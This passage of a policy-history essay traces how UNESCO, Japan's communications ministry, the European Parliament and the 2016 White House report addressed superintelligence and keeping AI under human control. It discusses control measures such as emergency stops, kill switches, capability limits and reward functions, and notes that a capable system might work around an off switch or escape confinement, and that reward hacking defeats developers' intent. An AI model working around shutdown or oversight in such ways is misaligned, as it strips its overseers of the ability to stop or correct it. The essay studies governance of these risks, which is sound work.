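In September 2017, the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST) adopted a report on the ethics of robotics. COMEST is a group of experts that advises UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* says the work followed an initiative from Pugwash, an international movement of scientists against weapons of mass destruction, whose president has a seat on the commission. British Pugwash stressed the report's treatment of armed robots, while Gènéthique's *UNESCO's ethics commission publishes a report on robotics* gave more space to robots in transport, health care, education and the home, and to who is responsible for what robots do.

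In an earlier draft, the working group had speculated further ahead, writing that "one should not exclude the possibility of future robots' sentience", or of emotions and moral status (quoted in Cátedra UNESCO de Bioética's *UNESCO science experts explore robots' rights*). This concerns what people might owe to robots rather than whether people could control them.

A year later, UN News (2018) described the danger itself in an article about a public discussion of AI. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher and member of COMEST, led the discussion, which UNESCO held on 11 September 2018. The article defined general AI as "machine-based intelligence that resembles basic human intelligence" and reported that some "legislators and technologists" worried that such AI "could develop superintelligence capabilities at an exponential rate, escaping human control".

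That sentence covers general AI, an intelligence explosion and loss of control, which makes it more specific than UNICRI's in 2015. Its definition sets a lower standard than the usual one, because a machine could resemble "basic" human intelligence and still be unable to do most skilled work. The attribution matters more for judging the text's authority, because UN News, which belongs to the secretariat, reported other people's worries and gave no view of its own on the risk. The article appeared in the same month as Guterres's strategy. UN staff were evidently familiar with the idea by then, and it was easier to include in a journalist's introduction than in a plan with commitments.

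COMEST then produced a preliminary study of AI ethics in 2019. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation* records that in November of that year the General Conference of UNESCO's member states instructed the agency's head to draft an international standard on AI ethics, in the form of a recommendation, and submit it in 2021. This decision has far more authority than anything Bostrom, UNICRI or UN News had said about superintelligence, but it covers the ethics of AI as a whole and singles out no particular danger.

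### Counting existential risks in UN documents

These examples suggest that the UN paid the subject little attention, but they are a small sample. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson examined a much larger one in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers* (*Risk Analysis*, 2020), which looked at how documents in the UN Digital Library discuss existential risks. They counted 97 mentions, of which 67 (69%) concerned nuclear war. That leaves 30 for AI, engineered diseases, supervolcanoes, every other threat, and existential risk as a general category. They described these other mentions as "scant".

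They concluded that the UN was giving inadequate attention to such threats, and urged member states to press for action on AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanic eruptions. They cited the UN's existing work on nuclear war and on asteroids and comets that might hit Earth as models. The asteroid work shows that governments can prepare for an unlikely disaster, but it is less helpful as a guide to what they should do about AI. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's orbit and largely agree on how to calculate the chance of a collision, whereas AI researchers disagreed about whether an uncontrollable machine was even possible.

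A count based on keyword searches can miss relevant texts and include irrelevant ones. A search for "existential risk" would miss UNICRI's phrase "risks of an existential nature", and a search for "superintelligence" would miss the hyphenated "Super-Intelligence". A search of documents would also miss Bostrom's talk, which survives as a video. A search for "existential threat" could include a diplomat's remark about a danger to one country or industry rather than to humanity.

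Even in a perfect count, a consultant's remark and a General Assembly resolution would each be one mention, and mentions that accept a risk would be counted together with those that dismiss it. Boyd and Wilson's figures are therefore good evidence that nuclear war dominated the UN's written discussion of human survival, but weaker evidence of what officials thought about AI.

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) drew on interviews with people who worked on the governance of emerging technologies, including civil servants at the UN, the European Commission, the US Congress and the British government. Scepticism was one of its four main themes, along with realism, influence and governance outside government. If sceptical officials were common at the UN, there may have been few mentions partly because officials thought the danger was remote, and not only because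 they had not heard of it.

In 2021 Guterres addressed existential risk as a category in his report *Our Common Agenda*. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes him as calling action on it an "ethical imperative".

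## Japan's controllability principle, 2016–2017

In April 2016, six months before the White House report, a group of Japanese experts turned part of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* into a checklist for engineers. Japan's communications ministry had convened the group that February to advise it, under Osamu Sudo of the University of Tokyo. Its members included computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists. They studied "AI network systems", meaning communication networks that include AI, because they expected most AI to go online eventually.

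### A reply to the fear of being ruled

Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the group's interim report, *ＡＩネットワーク化が拓く智連社会（ＷＩＮＳ）* (2016), on 15 April. Its title refers to a future "wisdom network society". A month earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol. In their introduction, the experts noted that AI was increasingly outplaying people at Go and shogi, and that some pessimists feared it would eventually defeat humanity intellectually, take people's jobs and rule them. They replied that people still design AI systems and make the rules of the game, and should therefore work out guidelines while the technology is young.

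This reply is weak on its own, since people also wrote the instructions that led the robot vacuum cleaner to dump its dirt. But the experts did not rely on it for long, and later chapters discuss how people might lose control of systems they had designed themselves.

They were also less dismissive of superhuman AI than the introduction suggests. In a footnote on the singularity, they summarised a 2015 report by an earlier study group. That group had asked whether anyone could build an AI that completely surpasses human intelligence, when this might happen, and whether such an AI could reproduce itself. Most members thought that by 2045 AI would outdo people at some things but would not match them if the comparison included the human body and social life. The group concluded that AI that surpasses people is achievable over a longer period.

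The interim report's chapter on risk divides the spread of AI into four stages:

1. AI systems work separately to help people.
2. They form networks with one another.
3. They extend human abilities, for instance through links to the brain.
4. People and AI coexist, with AI all around them.

The experts expected loss of control in the fourth stage, when a highly autonomous system might run wild. They also separated risks whose likelihood and damage can be estimated, such as drone accidents, from uncertain ones, such as humanity losing control of AI network systems.

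For uncertain risks, the experts recommended imagining several scenarios, preparing for them, and revising the conclusions as knowledge improved. They also discussed the precautionary principle, which calls for action against serious or irreversible harm before scientists have proved it will happen. Critics object that preventing one risk can create another, and the experts left the question open.

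### Bostrom's methods in a list for engineers

The interim report proposed eight principles for AI research and development. The third was to ensure that people can control AI network systems, and the experts divided it into three kinds of work.

Developers would first assess what could make a system behave in unintended ways. Many different AIs might interact badly on one network, or a user, an outsider or the AI itself might alter the system. Self-modification is also the starting point of Good's intelligence explosion, but here it is only a possible cause of malfunction, with no suggestion that the machine would become vastly more intelligent.

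The experts then designed the means of control, following Bostrom closely. They listed one group of methods that limit what a system can do, which included restrictions on its access to networks and the outside world, limits on its abilities, and an emergency stop. The other group shapes what a system tries to do through its rules, goals, procedure for making value judgements and reward function, which is the score that a learning system tries to raise. For the vacuum cleaner, an off switch belongs to the first group, and deducting points for dirt that the machine puts back on the floor belongs to the second. The footnotes cite the pages of *Superintelligence* that discuss each group, and the wider principle cites the research priorities attached to the 2015 open letter.

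Finally, the experts wanted to manage control of systems while they were running. They asked who should hold the right of control when many systems work together, and whether engineers could contain an AI by separating parts of the network.

This is an unusually thorough treatment for an official text of early 2016, but nearly every item under design and management is a subject for study. The experts listed an emergency stop but did not ask whether a capable system might work around it.

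### The proposal at Takamatsu

Two weeks later, the principles reached the Group of Seven (G7). Early press coverage made the plan sound stricter than it turned out to be. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016) reported from Tokyo that Japan wanted international rules "with which AI developers will have to comply". It mentioned predictions that AI would exceed the human brain by 2045 and growing calls for systems to stop AI from running out of control and harming people.

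Sanae Takaichi, the communications minister, chaired the G7 information and communication ministers' meeting in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. She proposed that the G7 lead international discussions on AI's social and economic effects and on principles for developing it, with help from bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which sets many non-binding international standards. The Japan Times (2016) reported her saying that the other ministers generally supported her call for further discussion.

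Her one-page handout, the ministry's *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*, covers each of the eight principles in one sentence. The third is "Ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans". The handout does not mention the emergency stop, the reward function or the self-modifying AI, so a minister who read nothing else would have had no reason to connect the principle with superintelligence.

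In slides for a later UN forum, Tsuchiya (2018) described Takaichi's proposed framework as "non-regulatory and non-binding" and said the participating countries had agreed to her proposal. They had agreed only to hold talks, not to adopt the principles. Fear does not seem to have been Takaichi's main motive. In a 2026 statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Takaichi, by then prime minister, recalled having had "great expectations for the potential of AI" when she made the proposal.

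The ministry's *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016), the expert group's final report, records that on 2 June the cabinet adopted a growth strategy that named transparency and controllability as examples of what AI developers should bear in mind. The cabinet also promised to promote discussion of international principles on these matters. A related government timetable assigned the work to the communications ministry and the Cabinet Office, in two phases running to fiscal year 2021.

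Controllability was part of adopted government policy, with named offices responsible for it, four months before the White House report. But the cabinet had approved only a topic for discussion, much as the US Congress did in its 2003 nanotechnology law. The passage doesn't describe what might happen if people lost control.

### Hijacked robots and stray robots

The final report, dated 20 June 2016, followed the advice to imagine scenarios. The experts chose robots because physical machines make the risks easier to picture. The slide version of *ＡＩネットワーク化の影響とリスク* (2016) lists twenty scenarios, each with an expected stage, a likelihood, a level of damage and a response. The following three concern control most directly.

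| Scenario | Stage | Likelihood | Damage | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes over a robot's firmware (its built-in software) or sends it an illegitimate update | First | Low | Large | Disconnect the robot, stop or restart it, then restore it |
| A partly self-driving car fails, and its driver is too out of practice to take over | First (2020s) | Medium | Medium | Tests and training to maintain driving skills |
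| Abandoned "stray robots" band together and demand political rights | Fourth | Low | Large | Register robots, and restrict in advance the development of AI that might rebel |

The hijacked robot in the first scenario might, for example, carry medicines around a hospital. Its operator should already have assessed how much danger a takeover would cause and how easily an attacker could tamper with updates. Once the robot malfunctions, the operator disconnects it from the network, stops it and restores the proper software. Meanwhile, the hospital may have no other way to deliver the medicines and the fault may spread to other robots, both of which the experts listed as secondary risks. Afterwards, the operator shares information about the incident and explains the response.

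This is sensible advice for a hijacked machine, but it does not address the off-switch problem.

In April the experts had expected loss of control in the fourth stage. After the exercise, they concluded that small, local losses of control could come much earlier and needed a prompt response. They warned that one failure might set off others across a network. This made the problem more urgent for officials, but it changed what "loss of control" meant in practice, from humanity losing control of AI to an operator losing control of a robot or a car.

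None of the twenty scenarios ends in human extinction. The scenario about stray robots comes closest to a science-fiction rebellion, and the proposed response is unusually strong because it would restrict some AI before anyone built it. The experts were unsure whether robots could become intelligent enough to demand rights, or would demand them if they could. The scenario also assumes that a machine would want something for itself, such as the vote, which Bostrom's calculator-building superintelligence would not.

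The final report presents general AI mainly as an opportunity. One recorded opinion was that Europe and America led in narrow AI, so Japan should use general AI to drive the next industrial revolution. Another was that Japan should press other countries to develop general AI openly. The experts did not connect either proposal with the risk of losing control.

### The guidelines of July 2017

A successor body, the Conference toward AI Network Society, took over the work and published its *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* on 28 July 2017. The ministry announced the draft in its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft added a ninth principle, collaboration, which asks developers to consider whether AI systems can connect and work with one another. This principle grew out of the 2016 report, which had already made cooperation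 between systems a separate task, and was not a response to new fears about AI.

The wording on control weakened from a 2016 principle of *ensuring* that people could control AI systems to a 2017 request that developers *pay attention to* controllability.

According to the comments on the principle, developers should try to check a system in two ways before release. Verification tests whether the system meets its formal specification, and validation tests whether it does what people need. The vacuum cleaner that recycles its dirt would pass verification but fail validation. The guidelines call this problem "reward hacking", in which a system formally achieves its goal but defeats the developer's intention. They also mention systems that start to behave in unintended ways because they keep learning after release. Developers can look for both problems in a laboratory or a sandbox, which is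 a closed computing environment.

The second step is for developers to consider whether supervision of a system in use, such as monitoring and warnings, would be effective, and whether someone could step in to shut the system down, disconnect it or repair it. The supervisor may be a person or another trustworthy AI. An AI supervisor could help when a system acts too fast for people to follow, but someone must then establish that the supervising AI is trustworthy.

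The guidelines ask for this only as far as the characteristics of the technology allow. That qualification is their closest acknowledgement that some systems may be hard to control, and they do not say what a developer should do in that case. The wording leaves room either to withhold the system or to release it with weaker supervision.

The guidelines were written mainly for narrow AI, but their definition also covers general AI. It includes any software that can change its own outputs or programs by learning while in use. An email filter that learns from its user's clicks meets this definition, as would a general AI that rewrote its own code. However, the guidelines exclude development inside a secure closed space, partly to protect academic freedom. A laboratory could therefore build a very powerful system outside their scope if it kept the system confined. Vinge had warned NASA's audience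 in 1993 that confinement might fail for such a system.

The Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks had a different complaint about broad definitions. In May 2018 it sent an opinion to a separate government council that was drafting principles for a "human-centric" AI society. *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018) argued that the council had to specify which information systems it meant, because the answer would greatly change the content of the discussion. The company considered general AI first, and wrote that the technical feasibility of such systems was not yet in sight. The same objection applies to the 2017 guidelines, because advice that suits both an email filter and a hypothetical general AI is unlikely to be demanding enough for the general AI.

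Some of the ministry's advisers had raised related concerns in 2016. They wanted any principles to take account of competition, innovation and technical feasibility, and one opinion referred to balancing the accelerator, the steering wheel and the brake. The guidelines remained voluntary, and developers faced no penalty for ignoring them.

Treating control as an engineering requirement let officials start work without first settling the argument about the distant future. Even an official who thought superintelligence absurd could want delivery robots to stop when told. Testing before release and planning for shutdown are also sound first steps for more powerful systems. But the requirement did not become stricter as systems became more powerful. A developer could satisfy it by paying brief attention to controllability, whether the product was a toy or a machine that might outwit its makers.

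### What happened to the principle

The conference next drafted principles for people who use AI. Its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* (2018) do not include controllability among their ten principles, but parts of the idea appear in the points for discussion. Under "proper utilization", the conference asked when a person, such as a doctor, should decide whether to follow an AI's judgement. Under "collaboration", it warned of a "risk of loss of control" when users connect their AI to other systems. There was a reasonable case for the change, since a patient or a taxi passenger cannot redesign an AI. The conference also described both sets of principles as "Soft Law", so the 2017 guidelines still applied to developers to the same extent as before.

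The omission is harder to explain in the government's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* of March 2019, which addressed society as a whole. Its seven principles cover human-centred AI, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency. The cabinet had paired transparency with controllability in 2016, but only transparency still appears in the headings. Ichikawa (2025) observes more generally that Japan's AI strategies have emphasised ethics and governance less than those of other countries.

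The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and the G20 endorsed principles drawn from them in Osaka that June. In *Recommendations for the G7 Hiroshima Summit*, Sakamura traces both to the draft Japan presented at Takamatsu. Japan certainly helped start the discussion, but it is difficult to say how much its draft contributed to the result. By June 2016 the OECD's digital policy committee was already planning its own work on digitalisation, including AI.

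The OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI, from 2019, did not include controllability either. Governments agreed that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, and that developers and users should put safeguards in place, such as the capacity for a person to make the final decision. These provisions overlap with the Japanese principle, but they did not expressly require that anyone be able to stop a system. In May 2024, the OECD revised the principles to call for mechanisms that let people override, repair or safely decommission an AI system that behaves in undesired ways.

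## The European Parliament's robotics resolution, 2016–2017

On 31 May 2016, a month after the Takamatsu meeting, Mady Delvaux asked her colleagues in the European Parliament to recognise that AI might one day endanger "the survival of the species". Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the Legal Affairs Committee's rapporteur on robotics, the member who drafts the committee's text. In February 2017 the Parliament adopted a much-amended version, which kept the claim that AI could surpass human intellect but removed all mention of the danger.

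The European Parliament cannot propose laws, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. The Commission may refuse but must then give its reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained. A resolution of this kind therefore records the elected Parliament's position without binding anyone.

### The draft of May 2016

Most of the text concerned who should pay when a robot causes damage. *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016) proposed compulsory insurance, a register of advanced robots and a European agency for robotics and AI. The warning is in Recital I, one of the "whereas" clauses at the start of a resolution that give reasons for the numbered requests that follow.

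According to the recital, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If nobody prepared for this, humanity might struggle to control what it had created. It might then lose control of its own destiny and perhaps fail to survive.

This is close to Bostrom's conclusion, but Delvaux did not explain, as he did, why a more intelligent machine would be hard to control. But she connected loss of control with human extinction, which none of the twenty Japanese scenarios did, and she wrote more than four months before the White House report. The committee had not yet voted on the draft, so it carried only her own authority.

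It is unclear who suggested Recital I. The committee had set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015, nine days after the Future of Life Institute released its open letter, but there is no sign that the letter prompted this. In the explanatory statement attached to the draft, Delvaux wrote that the group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" and used their contributions. She did not name the experts there or discuss AI that surpasses people. She told Weng, in *A European perspective on robot law*, that she was fascinated by new technologies but was not a scientist, and that she had studied Latin, Greek and French and worked as a teacher before entering politics. Her background doesn't explain Recital I, though it may explain why the draft opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague.

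Delvaux did not ask for any action on the warning. She asked the Commission to legislate for developments foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, and to update the law if robots later became more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. A machine that surpasses people in "a few decades" would arrive after that period. She also asked for research programmes with a quick check on their results, to find out what the real risks and opportunities were.

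The annexed code of conduct contains two measures for keeping robots under control. Engineers should make a robot's actions reversible where possible, so that users can undo mistakes, and designers should include "kill switches" where these are consistent with reasonable design objectives. Neither measure was aimed at a superhuman machine, and a kill switch helps only if the machine does not work around it.

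With the phrase "if not prepared for", Delvaux presents the danger as a reason to prepare. She therefore accepts in her draft that the risk is real, but she doesn't make anyone responsible for preparing for it.

### Five amendments

The committee's members tabled hundreds of amendments. The first volume, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), is dated 26 October and contains five amendments to Recital I.

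| Amendment | Proposed by | Change | Effect on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the recital | Removes the possibility and the danger |
| 61 | Axel Voss | Stop after the claim that AI could surpass people | Removes the danger |
| 62 | Angel Dzhambazki | Replace "prepared for" with "closely monitored" and add "at some future point" | Keeps the danger but makes it vaguer |
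| 63 | Notis Marias | Add that AI could surpass people "to some degree" | Keeps the danger |
| 64 | Mady Delvaux | Replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" | Keeps the danger without a date |

None of the five came with a written justification, but the same members' other proposals give some clues. Schaake, Kallas and van Miltenburg, all liberals, also wanted to delete the opening recital about Frankenstein. They proposed a new one on the economic benefits of machine learning and the need to prevent discrimination and keep automated decisions understandable. Kallas, who later became Estonia's prime minister, explained her view in the plenary debate of February 2017. According to the transcript, the European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), she told members that anyone who thinks of robots in terms of *Star Wars* and *Terminator* will "get it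 wrong", because robots and AI are already part of daily life. This is a fair objection to basing policy on films, but it doesn't answer Recital I, which made a claim about intelligence and control that did not depend on robots like those in the films.

Voss, a German Christian Democrat, made the most influential cut. The English text of his version ended one sentence ungrammatically, with AI surpassing human capacity "in a manner".

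Dzhambazki's small change would have altered the advice, because monitoring means watching for trouble and then reacting, while preparation means doing the work beforehand. Bostrom had told UN delegates that people need control mechanisms before they build a superintelligence. If he was right, an inspector would discover an uncontrollable machine too late.

Marias's wording is awkward for a different reason. Computers had already surpassed people to some degree by 2016, at Go for example, without threatening anyone's survival. The warning makes sense only for a machine that far surpasses people at many things.

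Delvaux's original date was defensible. In the survey that Beckstead and Ord reported, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do most human jobs by 2050. She replaced the date with "a long-term perspective", perhaps hoping to save the rest of the recital.

### The recital that Parliament adopted

The recital is Recital P in the final text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). It states only that there is ultimately a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". This wording combines Delvaux's change to the timing with Voss's deletion.

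The cut probably happened during negotiations in the committee. Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures, lists separate roll-call votes in plenary on several other recitals but none on Recital P. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* records that the committee approved its version on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Of the seven members who had proposed changes to the recital, only Delvaux and Dzhambazki are listed as present for that vote. The political groups had their own negotiators, who may have settled the wording.

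Recital P resembles the clause in the 2003 American nanotechnology law, which also named AI beyond human capacity without describing any harm. The recital no longer mentions a risk, so it doesn't dismiss, defer or accept one. The draft presented the danger as a reason to prepare, but the adopted wording doesn't make clear what the possibility of such AI is a reason for, and an enthusiast could read it as good news.

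The Parliament also dropped the draft's most optimistic forecast, that robotics and AI had the potential for "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term. Delvaux, Marias and Dzhambazki had each proposed removing it. The removal of both this forecast and the most pessimistic one, that intelligent machines might endanger people, suggests that members disliked distant predictions in general and were not only trying to avoid alarm. The Parliament kept the draft's literary opening, which notes that people have fantasised about intelligent machines since Pygmalion.

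Anyone who cites "the survival of the species" as the European Parliament's position is quoting Delvaux's draft.

### Control, research and Asimov's laws

Some related ideas reached the adopted text, mostly by other routes. In paragraph 3, the European Parliament called it essential to guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". This wording came from amendment 161, which appears in Parltrack's *20 Amendments of Marco ZULLO related to 2015/2103(INL)*. Zullo, an Italian member, also wanted intelligent machines to have real-time status indicators for users and a "black box" to record their decisions and the logic behind them. These requirements would make sense for a hospital robot or a driverless car, and nothing in his list refers to superintelligence.

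Paragraph 3 is nonetheless a strong demand if read literally. A guarantee of control "at all times" would rule out building any machine that its makers were not sure they could stop. Japan's guidelines of July 2017, by contrast, asked developers only to pay attention to controllability, as far as the technology allowed. But the Parliament did not define "intelligent machines", explain how anyone could give such a guarantee, or address the demand to a particular body. Paragraph 3 also urges developers to complement human abilities and not replace them, and asks for special attention to the emotional bonds that children, elderly people and people with disabilities might form with robots.

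The civil liberties committee had come closer to the original concern in its opinion of November 2016, printed with the European Parliament's committee report. The committee considered AI capable of learning by itself "or even evolving to self-modify", and wanted firm principles for such systems, for instance that a robot must obey and be controlled by a human being. It did not connect self-modification with an intelligence explosion. The committee approved the opinion by 47 votes to none, with 2 abstentions, but the phrase about self-modification did not appear in the final resolution.

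The recital on Asimov's laws contains what remains. Under these laws, which the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, a robot may not injure a human, must obey orders unless they conflict with that rule, and must protect itself unless that conflicts with either. Delvaux had written that "until such time, if ever" as robots became self-aware, the laws applied to the people who design, make and operate the robots, because nobody can convert the laws into machine code.

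Her practical point was sound, because a programmer would have to define "injure" precisely enough for a machine to apply it to surgery, boxing and bad financial advice. But her reference to self-awareness was misleading. Consciousness would not necessarily make the laws easier for a robot to follow, and a machine can escape control without being conscious. Eleftherios Synadinos, a Greek member, proposed deleting the recital. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni proposed removing the clause on self-awareness and extending the laws to autonomous and self-learning systems. The adopted Recital T drops self-awareness and applies the laws to the makers and operators of robots "with built-in autonomy and self-learning". On this point the amendments improved the draft, though the recital no longer includes any hint that machines could become radically different.

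The research request changed in the opposite direction from the warning. Delvaux had asked for short-term verification in her draft, but in paragraph 7 of the adopted text, Parliament asks the Commission and the member states to stimulate research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities" and calls for a structured public dialogue on the technologies' consequences as soon as possible. That request came almost word for word from the employment committee, which had made it in a passage about autonomous robots in the workplace and the safety of the people beside them.

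Paragraph 7 is the closest the resolution comes to assigning work on superhuman AI, and it names who should do it. However, it sets no budget or deadline for the long-term research and does not specify which risks to study. A government could reasonably claim to have complied by funding a study of robots and pensions in 2050. The paragraph therefore recognizes long-term risk in general, but not the particular danger that Delvaux had described.

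### The vote and the Commission's answer

Delvaux did not mention superhuman AI when she presented the text to the plenary on 15 February 2017. According to the European Parliament's transcript, she began by saying that robots and AI were not science fiction, since many kinds were already on the market, and then spoke about liability, safety standards, data protection, ethics and jobs. Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, still objected to "the fears raised in the report" and asked legislators to "keep our vision closer to the ground".

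The Parliament adopted the resolution the next day by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to its press release and several news reports. The summary in the Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, possibly from another vote on the file that day.

Delvaux's complaint about the result concerned jobs, not Recital P. Insurance Journal (2017) quoted her as disappointed that members had refused to consider possible damage to the job market. She had wanted them to take a general basic income seriously in case work became scarce. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported that she blamed a "coalition of the right" for refusing an open debate. The serious political fight was about money and employment, and the warning about extinction was dropped with little public argument.

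Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had answered for the Commission in the debate. He welcomed the text and agreed that Europe needed a coherent approach. He was cautious about the requested law, pointing out that EU rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was consulting on liability and reviewing its product liability law. He said the Parliament's proposals would need wider consultation and a thorough study of their effects before the Commission could draw conclusions. He also recognised a need to invest more in understanding AI's technical aspects and its effects on society, law and democracy.

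Moedas did not mention long-term risks or the possibility, raised in Recital P, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity. He told members that there were creative and social activities in which "robots cannot and will never replace us". He was trying to reassure workers, but this is hard to reconcile with the recital. Parltrack also lists a formal written response from the Commission in 2017. The Commission did not follow the resolution with a robotics law or agency, and turned first to ethics guidelines. Brussels sources had already called the draft far-fetched to Delano, a Luxembourg magazine, which also found the Commission unenthusiastic about an agency or a liability law.

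### The argument about electronic persons

Most newspaper readers heard about a different part of the text, in which Delvaux asked the Commission to explore several legal solutions for damage caused by robots. One was to give the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic persons", with specific rights and obligations, including making good any damage they caused.

Giving robots legal status would resemble giving it to companies, which are not human but can own money, sign contracts and pay compensation. If a care robot learned from experience and then injured a patient in a way that neither its maker nor its owner could have foreseen, the patient might be unable to show who was at fault. If the robot had legal status and its own compensation fund, the patient could claim from the fund.

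Critics thought legal personality for robots would let manufacturers escape responsibility, or that it confused machines with people. A study that the European Parliament published for the committee in October 2016 urged members to resist "calls to establish a legal personality based on science fiction". The adopted resolution still asked the Commission to explore the idea, but only "in the long run". It described electronic persons as responsible for damage and did not mention specific rights.

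Robohub's opinion piece *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) regretted that most reports of the committee's vote led with "personhood", arguing that the proposed code of ethics for engineers deserved more attention. The dispute continued into April 2018, when 162 experts criticised the resolution in an open letter to the Commission. Delvaux replied that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to examine the legal questions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*.

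Electronic personhood has very little to do with losing control of AI, because a compensation fund pays people only after the harm is done. The publicity about personhood therefore drew attention to what people and robots might owe each other and away from whether people could stop robots.

### Two later European texts

On 31 May 2017, exactly a year after Delvaux's draft, the European Economic and Social Committee adopted an opinion on AI. The committee is an EU advisory body that represents employers, workers and other civil society groups. Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member, was the rapporteur for the opinion.

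The opinion lists eleven areas in which AI raises concerns for society, including superintelligence, privacy, work and warfare. It reports Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could mean the end of humanity, and some experts' proposal for a kill switch or reset button for out-of-control systems. The committee called for a "human-in-command" approach, in which machines remain machines and people always keep control of them. It also rejected legal personality for robots, partly because makers who no longer had to pay for damage would have less reason to prevent it.

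The Parliament and the committee made nearly the same demand for human control a few months apart. Only the committee's opinion, which has less authority than the Parliament's resolution, also named superintelligence and described what might go wrong. The opinion attributed its most alarming claim to Hawking, which may have made the passage easier to accept. A recital states the Parliament's own reasons, so members who voted for Delvaux's original wording would have been endorsing the warning themselves.

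The work of the Commission's own advisers was edited in a similar way, but less heavily. In June 2018 the Commission appointed 52 people from universities, companies and civil society to a High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group published draft ethics guidelines that December, with a short passage on potential longer-term concerns. The examples in the main text were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and general AI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. The group placed these in the very distant future and acknowledged that its members disagreed about the draft's list of critical concerns.

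In the final guidelines of April 2019, the group kept the passage but moved the examples to a footnote. The footnote explained that some people count general AI and superintelligence among such concerns, while many others find them unrealistic. The group removed the reference to unsupervised self-improvement, which had been the most specific description of how control might be lost. In the main text, it still argued that rare events with a very large impact deserve consideration, and it called for regular assessment.

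Both versions deferred the risk, and neither assigned the assessments to a named office. The group spoke for its members, not for the Commission. Unlike the Parliament, it kept the argument that even an unlikely risk may be worth checking regularly if the harm could be very great.

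## The White House report and US research plans, 2016–2023

The White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, while Delvaux's sentence about the survival of the species was still in a committee draft in Brussels. The American report had far more authority. A subcommittee on machine learning and AI wrote it after a public consultation. The subcommittee's members came from twenty federal departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and NASA. The report is mostly about driverless vehicles, drones, jobs and biased algorithms, with about a page on general AI.

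### The page on general AI

The National Science and Technology Council defined general AI by its "apparently intelligent behavior," which avoids any argument about consciousness. The definition is still demanding, because a system has to match people at everything. A program that designed AI better than any engineer but could not do some everyday tasks would still be narrow AI. It could nonetheless start the process that Good described, which requires only skill at designing machines, so an official waiting for general AI might miss it.

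The council reported, and agreed with, a consensus among private-sector experts that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, said machines were very unlikely to match or exceed people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, or before late 2036.

The evidence in the report is less uniform than the word "consensus" suggests. A footnote gives expert estimates that range from 2030 to centuries later, and 2030 was only fourteen years away. The council also cited the survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which 80% of respondents expected human-level AI eventually and half thought it at least 50% likely by 2040. (Beckstead and Ord had given 2050 from the same survey, probably because they used only the answers of the most-cited researchers.)

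The council had good reasons to distrust early dates. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. One review of 95 predictions from between 1950 and 2012 found that most expected general AI within the next 20 years. But the council also cited a study in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, which should reduce confidence in predictions that general AI is at least 20 years away as well as in predictions that it will arrive soon.

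The forecast could still prove correct, but that looks much less likely than it did in 2016, because a single AI system can now write, translate and program, which used to require separate narrow systems.

After the forecast, the council summarised the idea of an intelligence explosion. In the "dystopian vision", machines would exceed people's ability to understand or control them. If computers also controlled many critical systems, people would lose control of their destiny at best and die out at worst. The council added in a footnote that an explosion was "far from certain" and might be impossible. Machine intelligence might instead keep increasing gradually "even after surpassing human intelligence".

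That alternative is only partly reassuring, because the council was proposing slower growth in machine capability without an upper limit. Gradual progress would give people more time to notice mistakes, but they would still eventually live alongside machines more capable than themselves.

The council contrasted the dystopia with "a more positive view" held by many researchers, in which intelligent systems work as helpers and teammates and "are designed to operate safely and ethically". The positive view assumes that someone will solve Bostrom's control problem, so the two are not really competing forecasts.

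### The argument for leaving policy alone

The council gave reasons for its verdict that super-intelligent machines should have little impact on current policy, which makes the verdict easier to test than most early official statements. The argument has three premises:

1. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears are justified.
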